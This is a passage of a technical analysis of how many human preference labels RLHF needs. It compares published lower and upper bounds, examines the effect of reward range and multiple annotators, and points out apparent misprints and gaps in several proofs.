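J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle part is at most zero because π̂ has the highest score. The last part is at most zero because the score is a worst case over a set that includes the truth. What remains is the error in scoring the best policy, which is at most 2f times the coverage number. When Σ is invertible, Theorem 3.2 therefore gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

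SubOpt(π̂) ≤ C·(Λ/γ)·√((d + log(1/δ))/n).

The lower bound has no counterpart to γ, which shrinks as the reward range grows. For a fixed reward range, the two bounds match up to a constant.

Only the best policy's coverage enters this bound, and that is what pessimism buys. Theorem 3.9 shows what can happen without it. One prompt has four answers, the true weights are (−1, 0.1, 0.9), and the annotator compares a₁ with a₂ in n − 1 pairs and a₂ with a₃ in a single pair:

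| Answer | Features | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1.0 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

The best answer is a₄, which appears in none of the comparisons. Its coverage number is still close to 1, at √(n/(n − 1)), because its only feature is the one in which a₁ and a₂ differ, and n − 1 labels measure that difference.

Plain maximum likelihood can fail here because only one label compares a₂ with a₃. With probability 0.27, the annotator picks a₂, the worse answer, and maximum likelihood then usually gives the first feature a positive weight. That weight makes a₁ score higher than a₄ and a₂ higher than a₃, so the policy picks a₁ or a₂ and loses at least 1. More labels comparing a₁ with a₂ can't correct this. The pessimistic method avoids a₁ and a₂ because, after one label, its set still contains weights that make the first feature very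 bad.

Zhu and colleagues multiply the probability 0.26 by 0.5, to allow for an unusual split of the other labels, and get a loss above 0.1. Their proof covers only n > 500, but the theorem does hold for every n > 1, as they state. If a₁ wins w of its comparisons with a₂ and loses l, the estimated first weight is positive whenever w − 4.1·l < 5.1. For any n, this condition fails with a probability of about 2% at most. The expected loss is therefore at least 0.26 for every n > 1, more than twice the published figure.

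Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024) study RLHF without pessimism in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*. Apart from a term for the KL penalty, they also find a loss of order √(d/n), but multiplied by a factor that depends on how well the data cover the worst-covered direction in feature space. In the four-answer example with little regularisation, that factor is at least about √n, which cancels the benefit of more data.

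### Many annotators with unrelated tastes

Park and colleagues carry the bound over to N annotators who each get a policy of their own. Their Theorem 3.3 covers k > 6, Λ ≥ 2 and N_p ≥ CkΛ². For each annotator, every method has a worst-case loss of at least

C·Λ·√(k/N_p).

This is the single-annotator bound with k in place of d and N_p in place of n. The number of annotators doesn't appear in it, so with k = 12, Λ = 2, N_p = 2,500 and the constant 0.053, the bound is 0.007 whether there is one annotator or ten thousand.

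To see why, take two problems that differ only in annotator 1's hidden sign on one prompt. Every other annotator's labels have the same distribution in both problems, so they add nothing to the KL divergence. This holds even if the method is given the shared features ψ exactly.

The argument depends on the family containing every combination of tastes. If a developer knew that all annotators had the same weights, the developer could pool their labels, and N·N_p would replace N_p. Real annotators presumably fall between these two cases, so a method that exploits similarities between people may do better than √(k/N_p) on actual data. But it can't guarantee this for someone whose tastes are unlike everyone else's.

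Park and colleagues also give an upper bound, again for a pessimistic method. One of its terms, of order √(k/N_p), comes from estimating the annotator's own weights. Another comes from learning the shared features, and other people's labels help reduce it. If the shared features are a linear compression of the raw ones, the upper bound still exceeds the lower bound by a factor of √k. The theorem concerns N separate policies, so it doesn't apply directly to one policy for an aggregated reward, where errors in different people's estimated rewards may cancel.

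The proof in their appendix contains a misprint. It gives a₁ a sampling weight of (1 − 2Λ²)/S and a₂ a weight of 2Λ²/S, but at Λ = 2 the first weight is −7/S, and a probability can't be negative. Zhu and colleagues have 2/Λ² where this proof has 2Λ².

The appendix also swaps the two answers, so correcting the fraction alone is not enough. Most of the labels would then fall on a₁, whose reward is uncertain, so the KL divergence would lose its factor 1/Λ² and Λ would drop out of the bound. The proof works with the original shares, 2/Λ² for a₁ and 1 − 2/Λ² for a₂.

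The theorem also has the same problem with the sample size, with k in place of d, though it is tolerable for small k. With rewards of ±Δ and 0, Λ = 2 and B = 1, the bound holds with 128 or more pairs per annotator at k = 12. If people's rewards depended on 4,096 separate features, the same construction would need about 15 million pairs from each person.

### Two results from 2026

In the theorem of Zhu and colleagues, the analyst picks the limit Λ. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead derives coverage from a common way of producing pairs, in which a starting model writes both answers. The target policy maximises reward minus γ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The coverage factor C_R, which plays the role of Λ², compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary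 under the starting model, for the worst starting model within a distance R of the target.

Their lower bound uses one prompt, d answers and a nearly uniform target policy. The worst starting model makes one answer about e^R times as likely as each of the others, so C_R is of order e^R. With R = 5 and ten answers, the model would write the favoured answer 94% of the time and each of the others 0.6% of the time. Both answers would be the same in 89% of pairs, and the labels on those pairs would carry no information.

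For any method that learns from such a fixed dataset, the errors in the d weights sum to at least a constant times d·√(C_R/n), or an average of √(C_R/n) per weight. The KL divergence between the target and the learned policy is at least a constant times C_R/n, as long as this bound does not exceed 1/d².

These bounds are on estimation error and KL divergence, so they can't be compared directly with Λ√(d/n), but they do suggest how the penalised objective behaves. A short calculation shows that the loss of a policy π̂ under that objective equals γ times the KL divergence of π̂ from the target. The theorem has the two policies in the opposite order, but the order hardly matters when they are close. The penalised loss should then be of order γ·C_R/n, which falls faster than 1/√n. This is because a penalised policy spreads its probability smoothly over the answers, so a small error in the rewards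 moves it only slightly, whereas without the penalty the same error can make the policy switch to the wrong answer.

Kim and colleagues contrast training on a fixed dataset with on-policy training, in which the current model writes new answers for each round of labelling. As the model approaches the target, the new pairs cover the target better. In their summary, reaching an error of ε takes about C_R/ε² labels with a fixed dataset and about C_R·log(1/ε) with on-policy training.

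The second figure can't be right for arbitrarily small ε. The two-problem argument also applies to methods that choose their comparisons as they go, so these methods still need on the order of 1/ε² labels. This is consistent with their own proof, which bounds the squared error in each round by the product of a coverage factor of at least 1 and a term that shrinks only like log(n)/n, where n is the number of labels per round. Fresh answers keep poor coverage from multiplying the 1/ε² requirement, but they don't remove it.

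Their chat experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on labels without a separate reward model. The model's length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark rose from 32% to 41% with fixed pairs and to 45% after three rounds of fresh pairs.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far M comparisons can lift a policy above its starting point. They draw each answer's reward independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p, and answers have no features in common. The expected gain over a policy that ignores rewards is then at most

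σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy.

The part with M arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about any others. On average about 2pM of those answers suit the prompt, and the expected maximum of that many normal variables exceeds their mean by roughly σ·√(2·log(2pM)). The argument doesn't use the noise in the labels, so the limit applies even to an annotator who never makes a mistake. Comparing all pairs among about √(2M) answers comes within a factor of √2 of the limit when M and K are large.

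If every answer suits every prompt and K is large, the gain is at most 3.0σ with 50 comparisons and 4.3σ with 5,000. At p = 0.1, the limit for 50 comparisons falls to 2.2σ. If K = 2, the gain is at most 2σ for any number of comparisons.

This slow growth is compatible with a loss that falls like 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues fix the features and measure the worst-case distance to the best policy. Aouad and colleagues measure the average gain over the starting policy when rewards are random, and in their model a new comparison helps mainly by adding new candidate answers. Which result is more relevant depends on how well judgements about one answer predict judgements about others. They predict well when there are few features, so the bound Λ√(d/n) is more relevant in that case. If answers share no features, an annotator's labels are useful only for the answers that annotator has seen.

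Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a reward model with 70 billion parameters. They trained smaller reward models on these labels and then optimised against those smaller models. The gain closely followed √(log M), with R² between 97% and 99%. Because one model supplied all the labels, the experiment matches the single-annotator case and includes no disagreement between people.

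## How the reward range changes the number of pairs

The upper bound of Zhu and colleagues weakens, through the constant γ, as the reward range D grows, because the logistic curve is flat at large reward differences. Their lower bound, Λ√(d/n), does not depend on D.

### Information in a nearly certain choice

Suppose an annotator values answer a above answer b by either x or x + 0.2. If x = 0, the annotator picks b about 500 or 450 times in 1,000. If x = 5, the annotator picks b about 6.7 or 5.5 times in 1,000. It takes far more labels to tell 6.7 from 5.5 than to tell 500 from 450.

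For a small shift δ in the reward difference, the KL divergence per label is about δ²/2 times the slope of the logistic function at x, which is

1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ).

At x = 0 the slope is 1/4, which gives the δ²/8 rule. The number of labels needed to detect a given shift is inversely proportional to the slope, so it is cosh²(x/2) times the number needed at x = 0, or about eˣ/4 times for large x.

| Reward difference x | Chance of picking the better answer | Slope | Pairs needed, relative to x = 0 |
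|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 38 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

A method needs the extra pairs to measure the size of the reward difference, since its sign is easy to find. The size matters when the method must rank two good answers that the annotator has compared only with a much worse third one.

### Where the range enters the upper bounds

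The error of the maximum-likelihood weights depends on the noise in the labels and on the curvature of the likelihood, meaning how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from the best ones. In the proof of Zhu and colleagues, the error is at most the noise divided by the curvature. Each label contributes curvature equal to the slope at its reward difference, so they take the smallest slope in the range:

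γ = 1/(2 + e^D + e^(−D)).

For large D, γ is about e^(−D). The bound on the loss is proportional to 1/(γ√n), so the number of pairs needed to guarantee a given loss grows like 1/γ², or about e^(2D).

The printed lemma has LB where this formula has D. L is the maximum length of a feature vector and B is the maximum length of the weight vector, so a reward can range from −LB to LB, and the rewards of two answers can differ by as much as 2LB, which is D. The proof uses 2LB, as does a later theorem on rankings split into pairs. The misprint would make the required number of pairs grow only like e^D.

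Park and colleagues use two constants, η and κ. For Bradley–Terry labels, η is the smallest slope, the same as γ. They define κ as the inverse of the smallest slope, which is about e^D, but then state that κ = η. The definition and the equation can't both be right, since κ as defined is at least 4 and η is at most 1/4. Setting κ = η would also imply that shared features become easier to learn as the reward range widens.

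With κ as defined, their bound for an aggregated reward has one term proportional to κ and another proportional to 1/η, and each requires the number of pairs to grow like e^(2D). In their bound for personal policies, the term for shared features is proportional to κ/η, which requires the total number of pairs to grow like e^(4D).

### A lower bound that grows with the range

The published lower bounds have no factor that depends on the reward range because the three-answer construction compares answers with nearly equal rewards. If the reference answer's reward is far from the others, the bound does depend on the range. The result below comes from a direct calculation with Le Cam's method and is not a published theorem.

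Take one prompt with answers a, b and c. The annotator compares a with c and b with c, but never a with b.

| Answer | Reward in problem 1 | Reward in problem 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a | R_max | R_max − 2ε |
| b | R_max − ε | R_max − ε |
| c | −R_max | −R_max |

Choosing wrongly between a and b costs ε. Only the m labels that compare a with c can tell the problems apart, and the reward difference there is D or D − 2ε. The slope at x is below e⁻ˣ, so

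KL ≤ m·((2ε)²/2)·e^(2ε−D) = 2mε²·e^(2ε−D).

As in the earlier two-problem proof, the worst-case loss is at least (ε/4)·exp(−KL). If D ≥ 1 and m ≥ e^(D−1), set ε = e^((D−1)/2)/(2√m). This is at most ½, which keeps the KL divergence at or below ½ and gives

worst-case loss ≥ 0.046·e^(D/2)/√m.

With fewer than e^(D−1) labels, ε = ½ gives a loss of at least 0.076. Reducing the loss to t therefore takes at least 0.0021·e^D/t² labels comparing a with c. For t = 0.05, this lower bound is about 125 labels at D = 5 and 18,600 at D = 10.

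Assouad's method extends this to d/3 prompts, with a separate feature for each answer. If a share 2/Λ² of each prompt's pairs compare a with c, each prompt has 6n/(dΛ²) useful labels, and the bound becomes

worst-case loss ≥ 0.019·Λ·e^(D/2)·√(d/n)

for Λ ≥ 2 and n ≥ dΛ²·e^(D−1)/6. Here c is the reference answer in the coverage number, and the family limits each reward separately instead of limiting the sum of squared weights.

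### The gap between e^D and e^(2D)

The number of pairs grows like e^D in the lower bound and like e^(2D) in the upper bounds. Relative to comparisons at x = 0, the lower bound increases by a factor of 38 at D = 5 and 5,500 at D = 10, while the upper bounds increase by factors of 1,400 and 30 million.

If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, e^D is probably the right rate. Zhu and colleagues bound the noise in every label by the same constant, but a label's variance equals the slope of the logistic function at its reward difference. A nearly certain label therefore adds little curvature to the log-likelihood but also little noise.

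Their own large-sample theorem accounts for both. It shows that the covariance of the estimated weights approaches H⁻¹/n, where H is the matrix Σ with each pair weighted by its slope. Every slope is at least γ, so a pessimistic method that used H in place of Σ would have a loss of order Λ√(d/(γn)), and the number of pairs needed would grow as e^D. This argument holds only as n grows with d fixed. The finite-sample theorems of Zhu and colleagues and of Park and colleagues still have a factor of e^(2D).

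The faster growth may be realistic for annotators who sometimes slip. Suppose an annotator slips on 2% of labels and chooses at random. At x = 10, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the worse answer wins once in 22,000 labels, but with slips it wins about once in 100. The information in a label is the squared change in choice probability per unit of reward, divided by the label's variance. Slips keep the variance near 0.01 while the squared change falls like e^(−2x). Compared with x = 0, about 90 times as many pairs are then needed at x = 5, and 1.2 million times as many at x = 10.

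### Letting the method choose the pairs

The hard instance is hard only because the annotator never compares a with b. If someone can ask for that comparison, the two-answer bound of 0.15/√m applies, however far c's reward is below the rewards of a and b. But the person choosing the comparisons doesn't know in advance which answers are close in reward.

In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) propose XPO, a variant of DPO that adds a bonus for trying unfamiliar answers. In each round, the current model writes one answer and the starting model writes the other. As the current model improves, the difference in reward between the two answers grows. The bound on XPO's loss contains a factor e^(2D), so the number of labels it requires grows like e^(4D). Xie and colleagues call exponential dependence on the range an intrinsic feature of the Bradley–Terry model.

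In *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) show that changing the opponent can avoid exponential scaling with R_max, which is their name for D, the full width of the range. Their method, SE-POPO, runs in about D stages. In each stage, a fixed opponent model writes the second answer, and the policy learns to win against it as often as the best policy would. If the opponent is far below the best policy, the best policy wins almost every time. A policy that nearly matches this win rate must be better than the opponent by a constant amount of reward, and it becomes the opponent for the next stage.

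When the opponent is good enough, a small gap in win rate implies a reasonably small gap in reward. If an answer is at most 1 unit better than the opponent's, the reward gap between it and the best answer is at most 20·D times the gap in their win rates. Suppose D = 10, the opponent's answer is worth 0, the policy's answer 1 and the best answer 10. The policy wins 73% of the time and the best answer nearly always, so a 9-unit gap in reward produces a 27-point gap in win rate. If the opponent's answer were 9 units below the policy's, even a large improvement in the policy's answer would hardly change the win rate.

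SE-POPO needs on the order of d·D⁷/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors and the size of the reward class, to bring the loss below ε. This is polynomial in D but still large. D⁷ is greater than e^(2D) at D = 5 (78,000 versus 22,000) and only falls below it at larger D, such as D = 10 (10 million versus 485 million). The theorem assumes that win probabilities, rather than rewards, are linear in d features, so its d can differ from the d in Zhu and colleagues' bound. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that likewise optimises win rates instead of rewards to avoid exponential growth in D.

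In experiments with an 8-billion-parameter model, where a reward model supplied the labels, a simplified version of SE-POPO did slightly better than its competitors. After three rounds, its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 40.1%, compared with 38.2% for XPO and 36.1% for iterative DPO.

To test the choice of opponent separately, Chen and colleagues ran iterative DPO with the second answer coming from either the current model or the starting model. After three rounds, the resulting models beat the starting model 91% and 89% of the time, respectively. They report that average reward improved much more when the current model wrote both answers. Their table shows the opposite in the third round, but two entries seem to have been swapped, because the main results give iterative DPO the reward that the table lists for the other scheme. With those entries switched back, average reward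 rose from −3.35 to −0.02 between the second and third rounds when the current model wrote both answers, and from −4.09 to −2.63 when the starting model wrote one.

### Exponential bounds with a different cause

Some other exponential lower bounds arise because a model rarely produces good answers, rather than because each label carries little information. In these results, the target policy maximises reward minus a KL penalty with weight β. When β is small, the target policy can favour answers that the starting model almost never writes.

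| Result | Methods covered | What grows exponentially | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, Proposition 2.1 | Online, iterative and offline DPO | Labels | 1/(8β) |
| Foster and colleagues, Theorem 2.1 | Any method that asks for rewards on less than an eighth as many answers as exist | Answers drawn from the model | Up to 1/(2β) |
| Kim and colleagues, Theorem 2.2 | Any method using pairs from a fixed starting model | Labels | R, the allowed distance between the starting and target models' weights |
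| Calculation above | Any method limited to comparisons at distance D | Labels | D |

Proposition 2.1 of Xie and colleagues concerns a single prompt with two answers, one of which the starting model rarely writes. With constant probability, every policy that online DPO produces in the first ½·exp(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. At β = 0.01, that is about 134,000 rounds. If the annotator compared the two answers directly, the number of labels needed to identify the better one wouldn't depend on β. The proposition limits DPO without deliberate exploration but doesn't extend to all methods, since XPO's guarantee has no exponential in 1/β.

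Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, count labels and generated answers separately. In their theorem, rewards span a range of 1 and the feedback is a numerical reward for each answer, so the flattening of the logistic curve doesn't affect the result. One hidden answer is good, and the model has to generate it before anyone can score it. A method must either request at least an eighth as many rewards as there are possible answers, or generate on the order of min{e^(β²d/2), e^(1/(2β)), C*} answers. C* is an upper bound, over all answers, on the ratio of an answer's probability under the target policy to its probability under the starting model. Their method, SpannerSampling, needs a number of reward labels that is polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε, so the exponential requirement is on computation.

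Kim and colleagues summarise both results as showing that any learner, online or offline, needs exponentially many samples to find the best policy, although neither theorem gives this bound for labels. They also describe a way to select pairs by their features that removes the coverage factor and needs only two rounds.

### Comparing similar answers, and chains between distant ones

To decide which of two good answers is better, an annotator should compare them with each other, not with a poor answer. Measuring a large difference is another matter, because there a chain of intermediate answers helps. Under the Bradley–Terry model the differences along the chain add up to the whole. If n labels are split evenly over K equal steps, the estimated total has a variance of about

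K²·(2 + e^(D/K) + e^(−D/K))/n.

For a difference of 10, a standard error of 0.5 takes the following numbers of labels:

| Steps | Reward difference per step | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 88,000 |
| 2 | 5 | 2,400 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 910 |
| 10 | 1 | 2,000 |

The best step length is about 2.4, where the annotator picks the better answer 92% of the time. Shorter steps need more labels because their errors accumulate. At the best length, the number of labels grows like D² instead of e^D.

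The same calculation shows a limit to Zhu and colleagues' proposal to label the pairs whose feature differences the existing data cover worst. When rewards are linear, doubling a feature difference doubles the reward difference. Once the reward difference exceeds about 2.4 units, a longer feature difference makes the label less informative, even though the coverage number improves.

A chain needs intermediate answers, and a question with one correct solution may have none. This is rarely a problem with a single annotator, because the policy only needs to learn that the correct answer is better, and a few labels show that. It becomes a problem when one annotator's strong preference is weighed against the milder preferences of others, because the average then depends on how strong that preference is.

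## From one annotator to many: does the bound fall as annotators are added?

When every annotator gets a policy of their own, the loss of Λ√(k/N_p) can't fall as annotators join. A single policy for everyone only has to do well on the aggregated reward, and errors about different people may cancel. Park and colleagues nevertheless state the same rate for it. Under the same conditions as for personal policies, their Theorem 4.2 gives every method, for every value of α, a worst-case loss in the aggregated reward Agg_α of at least

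C·Λ·√(k/N_p).

N does not appear. Read literally, a panel of 10,000 people needs as many pairs per person as a panel of one.

Theorem 4.1 is the upper bound that this is supposed to match. With probability at least 1 − δ, a pessimistic method loses at most

C_r·√( c_α·[ k·κ²·L/(N·N_p) + ξ²·(k + log(N/δ))/(η²·N_p) + λB² ] ).

Here C_r is a coverage factor, c_α depends on α, L measures how many reward functions the method must choose among, and κ and η are the constants that worsen as the reward range grows. For Bradley–Terry labels ξ is at most 1, and λB² is a small regularisation term. The middle term contains k/N_p, which does not shrink as N grows, so the bound levels off at order √(k/N_p) however many annotators are added. Park and colleagues conclude that their method is near-optimal.

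### The proof of the lower bound, line by line

The proof in the version of 30 April 2024 is only a few lines long. It begins with the three-answer problems behind the bound for personal policies. It then claims that

loss in Agg_α ≥ Ω(sum of the N individual losses) ≥ Ω(Λ√(k/N_p)),

where Ω means "at least a constant times". For α = 0, the proof says that the left-hand inequality holds by definition. For other α, it adds that for every annotator i,

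exp(r_i(π*)) − exp(r_i(π′)) ≥ exp(−R_max)·|r_i(π*) − r_i(π′)|,

and that the right-hand side is again of order Λ√(k/N_p).

The problem starts at α = 0, where the aggregated reward is the average over the N annotators, so the "constant" in the left-hand inequality is 1/N. If one annotator loses Λ√(k/N_p) and the others lose nothing, the average loss is Λ√(k/N_p)/N. To get the stated rate, all or a fixed share of the annotators must lose Λ√(k/N_p) from the same learned policy on the same problem.

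The bound for personal policies doesn't provide this because it compares each annotator's policy with the best policy for that annotator, whereas π* is now the best policy for the group. An annotator who disagrees with the group gains when the learned policy departs from π*, and that gain cancels another annotator's loss.

The exponential inequality has the same gap. The slope of the exponential function is at least exp(−R_max) on the reward range, so the inequality is true whenever the annotator likes π* at least as much as π′. Otherwise the left side is negative and the right side positive. The line also leaves out α and the logarithm in Agg_α. Both are easy to restore. Raising r_i slightly raises Agg_α at the rate

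w_i = exp(α·r_i) / Σ_j exp(α·r_j),

which is annotator i's weight. The weights sum to 1, and none is smaller than exp(−2|α|R_max)/N. So if no annotator prefers π′ to π*, the loss in Agg_α is at least exp(−2|α|R_max) times the average individual loss. With R_max = 1 this factor is 0.14 at α = −1 and 0.0009 at α = −3.5. It doesn't depend on N, so a constant that may vary with α and R_max can absorb it.

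Two requirements still conflict. The annotators have to agree on the best answer, or their losses cancel. But if they agree, flipping the hidden sign changes the labels of all N annotators, so the KL divergence is summed over N·N_p labels instead of N_p.

### Three ways to choose the annotators' rewards

One prompt with two answers, a and b, is enough to show which rate is right for the average. Each of N annotators compares the two answers m times, and each annotator's reward difference between them is +ε or −ε.

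If everyone has the same sign, the labels pool and the bound is 0.15/√(N·m). In the three-answer construction, pooling turns the single-annotator bound into

0.053·Λ·√(k/(N·N_p)).

This version of the bound is sound for every α, because Agg_α returns the same reward when all N rewards are identical. In the earlier example with k = 12, Λ = 2 and N_p = 2,500, using 100 annotators lowers the bound from 0.007 to 0.0007.

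Now suppose a fair coin decides each annotator's sign independently. Pooling labels then no longer helps to find any one annotator's sign. But the average of N random signs is typically only about 0.8/√N in size, so the two answers differ by about 0.8·ε/√N on average. A method that ignored the labels would lose half of that. At the separation that makes the best method's loss largest, ε ≈ 1.4/√m, that loss is about 0.23/√(N·m). This figure comes from a normal approximation that assumes many annotators and many labels from each.

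Finally, suppose the method knows everyone's rewards except annotator 1's, and the others are exactly tied between a and b. Annotator 1's reward then determines which answer is best, and only that person's m labels help identify it. A wrong choice lowers the average reward by only ε/N, so the bound is 0.15/(N·√m).

| Annotators' rewards | Lower bound for the average | With N = 100 and m = 25 |
|---|---|---|
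| Rate claimed in Theorem 4.2 | 0.15/√m | 0.030 |
| Everyone shares one sign | 0.15/√(N·m) | 0.0030 |
| Independent signs | 0.23/√(N·m) | 0.0046 |
| One annotator unknown | 0.15/(N·√m) | 0.0003 |

No other pattern of signs would give the claimed rate. For ε below about 1, the share of all labels that favour a differs from one half by roughly a quarter of the average reward difference. A majority vote over all N·m labels therefore loses at most about 0.34/√(N·m) on any pattern.

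The same is true of the three-answer problems that Park and colleagues reuse, where each annotator's reward for the uncertain answer a₁, relative to a₃, takes one of two known values. If a fraction f of annotators hold the higher value, both the average reward and the pooled win rate are linear functions of f. We can therefore estimate the average reward from the pooled labels with an error that shrinks like 1/√N, even though we can't tell from them who holds which value.

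For the average, the construction supports Λ√(k/(N·N_p)), and the rate without N is false on the proof's own problems once N is large. When each annotator judges very few pairs and rewards can take many values, another family of problems does have a loss that extra annotators cannot remove. That loss comes from a bias that does not average out, which this proof does not use.

### Why the upper bound does not fall with N

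The upper bound looks like independent support for the lower one, but its proof discards any cancellation between annotators. Let e_i be the error in annotator i's estimated reward difference. For α = 0, the error in the aggregated reward is the average of the e_i. The proof replaces it with a larger quantity:

((e_1 + … + e_N)/N)² ≤ (e_1² + … + e_N²)/N.

The right-hand side is the mean squared error of one annotator's estimate, which does not shrink as annotators are added. Suppose 100 people each judge a pair 25 times and are nearly indifferent between the two answers. Each estimated reward difference has a standard error of 2/√25 = 0.4. The root mean square of the 100 errors is also about 0.4, but their average is typically about 0.04 in size, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel.

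The method has the same weakness. It scores a policy by its worst aggregated reward over all combinations in which each annotator's reward is close enough to its estimate. These include combinations where all 100 estimates are too high, which is extremely unlikely if the annotators' mistakes are independent. A method for averaged rewards could form its confidence set directly around the average weights, and that set could shrink as N grows, at least until bias in the individual estimates becomes the main source of error.

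For α ≠ 0, the proof has a more serious problem. It bounds how far an error in reward differences can change differences between exponentials, using the constant

C_α = max |(e^(αx) − e^(αy)) − (e^(αz) − e^(αw))| / (α·|(x − y) − (z − w)|)

over rewards x, y, z and w in the allowed range, and asserts that C_α is finite. With α = 1, take x = 1, y = 0, z = 0 and w = −1. Both reward differences equal 1, so the denominator is zero. The exponential differences are 1.72 and 0.63, so the numerator is not. The constant is infinite.

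This is again the problem of where to set the zero of each annotator's reward. Linear rewards can fix the zero by assumption, because every annotator then gives a reward of 0 to an answer whose features are all zero. A repaired proof would have to use this assumption, and would need data that cover the features well enough to determine each annotator's reward levels as well as the differences between rewards.

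### The minimum, where more annotators make the problem harder

If the aggregated reward is the smallest of the N rewards, the bound does not fall as annotators are added, because one annotator can determine the minimum. Suppose annotators 2 to N value both answers at 1, while annotator 1 values b at 0 and a at either +ε or −ε. The minimum is then always annotator 1's reward. Choosing the wrong answer lowers the aggregated reward by the full ε, and only annotator 1's labels depend on the sign. The bound is 0.15/√m for any N, and the three-answer construction gives Λ√(k/N_p) in the same way. So the rate in Theorem 4.2 is a correct lower bound in the limit α → −∞, provided something other than the comparisons fixes the zero point of each annotator's reward.

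In that example, the method is given the identity of the annotator who may be unhappy. Without this information, the loss grows with N, as a direct calculation shows. Let b be worth 0 to everyone. In the base problem, all N annotators value a at +ε, so a is best. In each of N rival problems, a different annotator values a at −ε instead. The minimum value of a across annotators is then −ε, so b is best.

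The chi-squared divergence is useful for comparing the base problem with a rival chosen at random. It is the sum over outcomes of (Q − P)²/P, where P is the base distribution and Q is the mixture of the rivals' distributions.

1. A single label from the changed annotator contributes a chi-squared divergence of 4·sinh²(ε/2), so m labels give at most exp(mε²) − 1.
2. Spreading the change evenly over N possible people divides this by N.
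3. Setting ε = √(log(N + 1)/m) makes the result at most 1.
4. The two error probabilities then sum to at least 1 − ½·√1 = ½.

A wrong choice costs ε in either case, so the larger expected loss is at least ε/4:

worst-case loss ≥ ¼·√(log(N + 1)/m).

With 25 labels per annotator, this rises from 0.04 for one annotator to 0.11 for 100 and 0.15 for 10,000. It rises because, among 10,000 satisfied annotators, a few will choose b so often by chance that they look dissatisfied, and a method can't easily tell them from someone who really is.

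The bound grows slowly as annotators are added. Going from 100 to 10,000 annotators roughly doubles the number of labels each must give to keep the bound the same. The loss can't grow much faster than this when each annotator compares the relevant answers directly and the reward range is moderate. If every individual estimate is within e of the truth, the minimum of the estimates is within e of the true minimum, and all N estimates are this accurate with high probability once e is of order √(log(N)/m).

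### Between the average and the minimum

For finite negative α, the answer depends on how much weight one annotator can have. The weight w_i is largest when annotator i's reward is −R_max and everyone else's is +R_max:

w_max = 1 / (1 + (N − 1)·exp(−2|α|R_max)).

If only this annotator's sign is unknown, the loss is about w_max times the loss for one annotator. The rate that does not depend on N therefore requires w_max to be a sizeable fraction. w_max reaches one half when 2|α|R_max = log(N − 1). For R_max = 1, this happens at |α| = 2.3 for 100 annotators, 3.45 for 1,000 and 4.6 for 10,000. At any fixed α, w_max tends to zero as N grows.

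A group of dissatisfied annotators can give a larger bound than a single one. Suppose M annotators have rewards near −R_max and share a hidden sign, while the rest have rewards of +R_max and are indifferent. The group's total weight grows with M, but the number of labels that reveal the sign also grows, which divides the bound by √M. The table shows the best choice of M for 1,000 annotators with R_max = 1.

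| α | Largest weight of one annotator | Best group size M | Lower bound, as a share of 0.15/√m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.03 |
| −1 | 0.007 | 156 | 0.05 |
| −2 | 0.05 | 19 | 0.12 |
| −3 | 0.29 | 3 | 0.32 |
| −3.45 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| −5 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |

In the middle of this range, the best group has about N·exp(−2|α|R_max) members, and the bound is about

0.15·exp(|α|R_max) / (2·√(N·m)).

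The bound still falls like 1/√N, but with a larger constant. At α = −2, a panel of 1,000 annotators gives about the same bound as a panel of 72 under the average. For positive α, the same calculation holds with the signs reversed, and the weight moves to whoever likes an answer most.

The product |α|·R_max matters more here than α alone. If a developer sets α = −2 expecting rewards between −1 and 1, but the rewards actually run from −3 to 3, the rule will be close to the minimum instead of close to the average.

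### Guarantees for Nash, average and worst-off welfare

The work by Zhong and colleagues on pluralistic alignment first appeared in March 2024 as *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024). It covers three welfare rules: the Nash product, the sum of rewards and the reward of the worst-off party. With one annotator per party, the upper bound for all three is of order

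N·√( k²/N_p + (d·k²·log d + k·log(N/δ))/(N·N_p) )

times a coverage number. The shared formula hides real differences between the rules. For the sum, the factor N is only a matter of units, and dividing by N gives a guarantee for the average. As in the theorem of Park and colleagues, that guarantee levels off as annotators join, because the proof adds up the sizes of the individual errors. For the worst-off party the factor N is unnecessary, since the minimum can't be off by more than the largest individual error.

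For the Nash product, the formula omits a factor of D^(N−1), which appears in the proof because an error in one party's reward is multiplied by the rewards of all the others. The omission is harmless if D is at most 1. With D = 2 and 100 parties, the factor is about 6 × 10²⁹, so the bound is too loose to be useful for a large panel.

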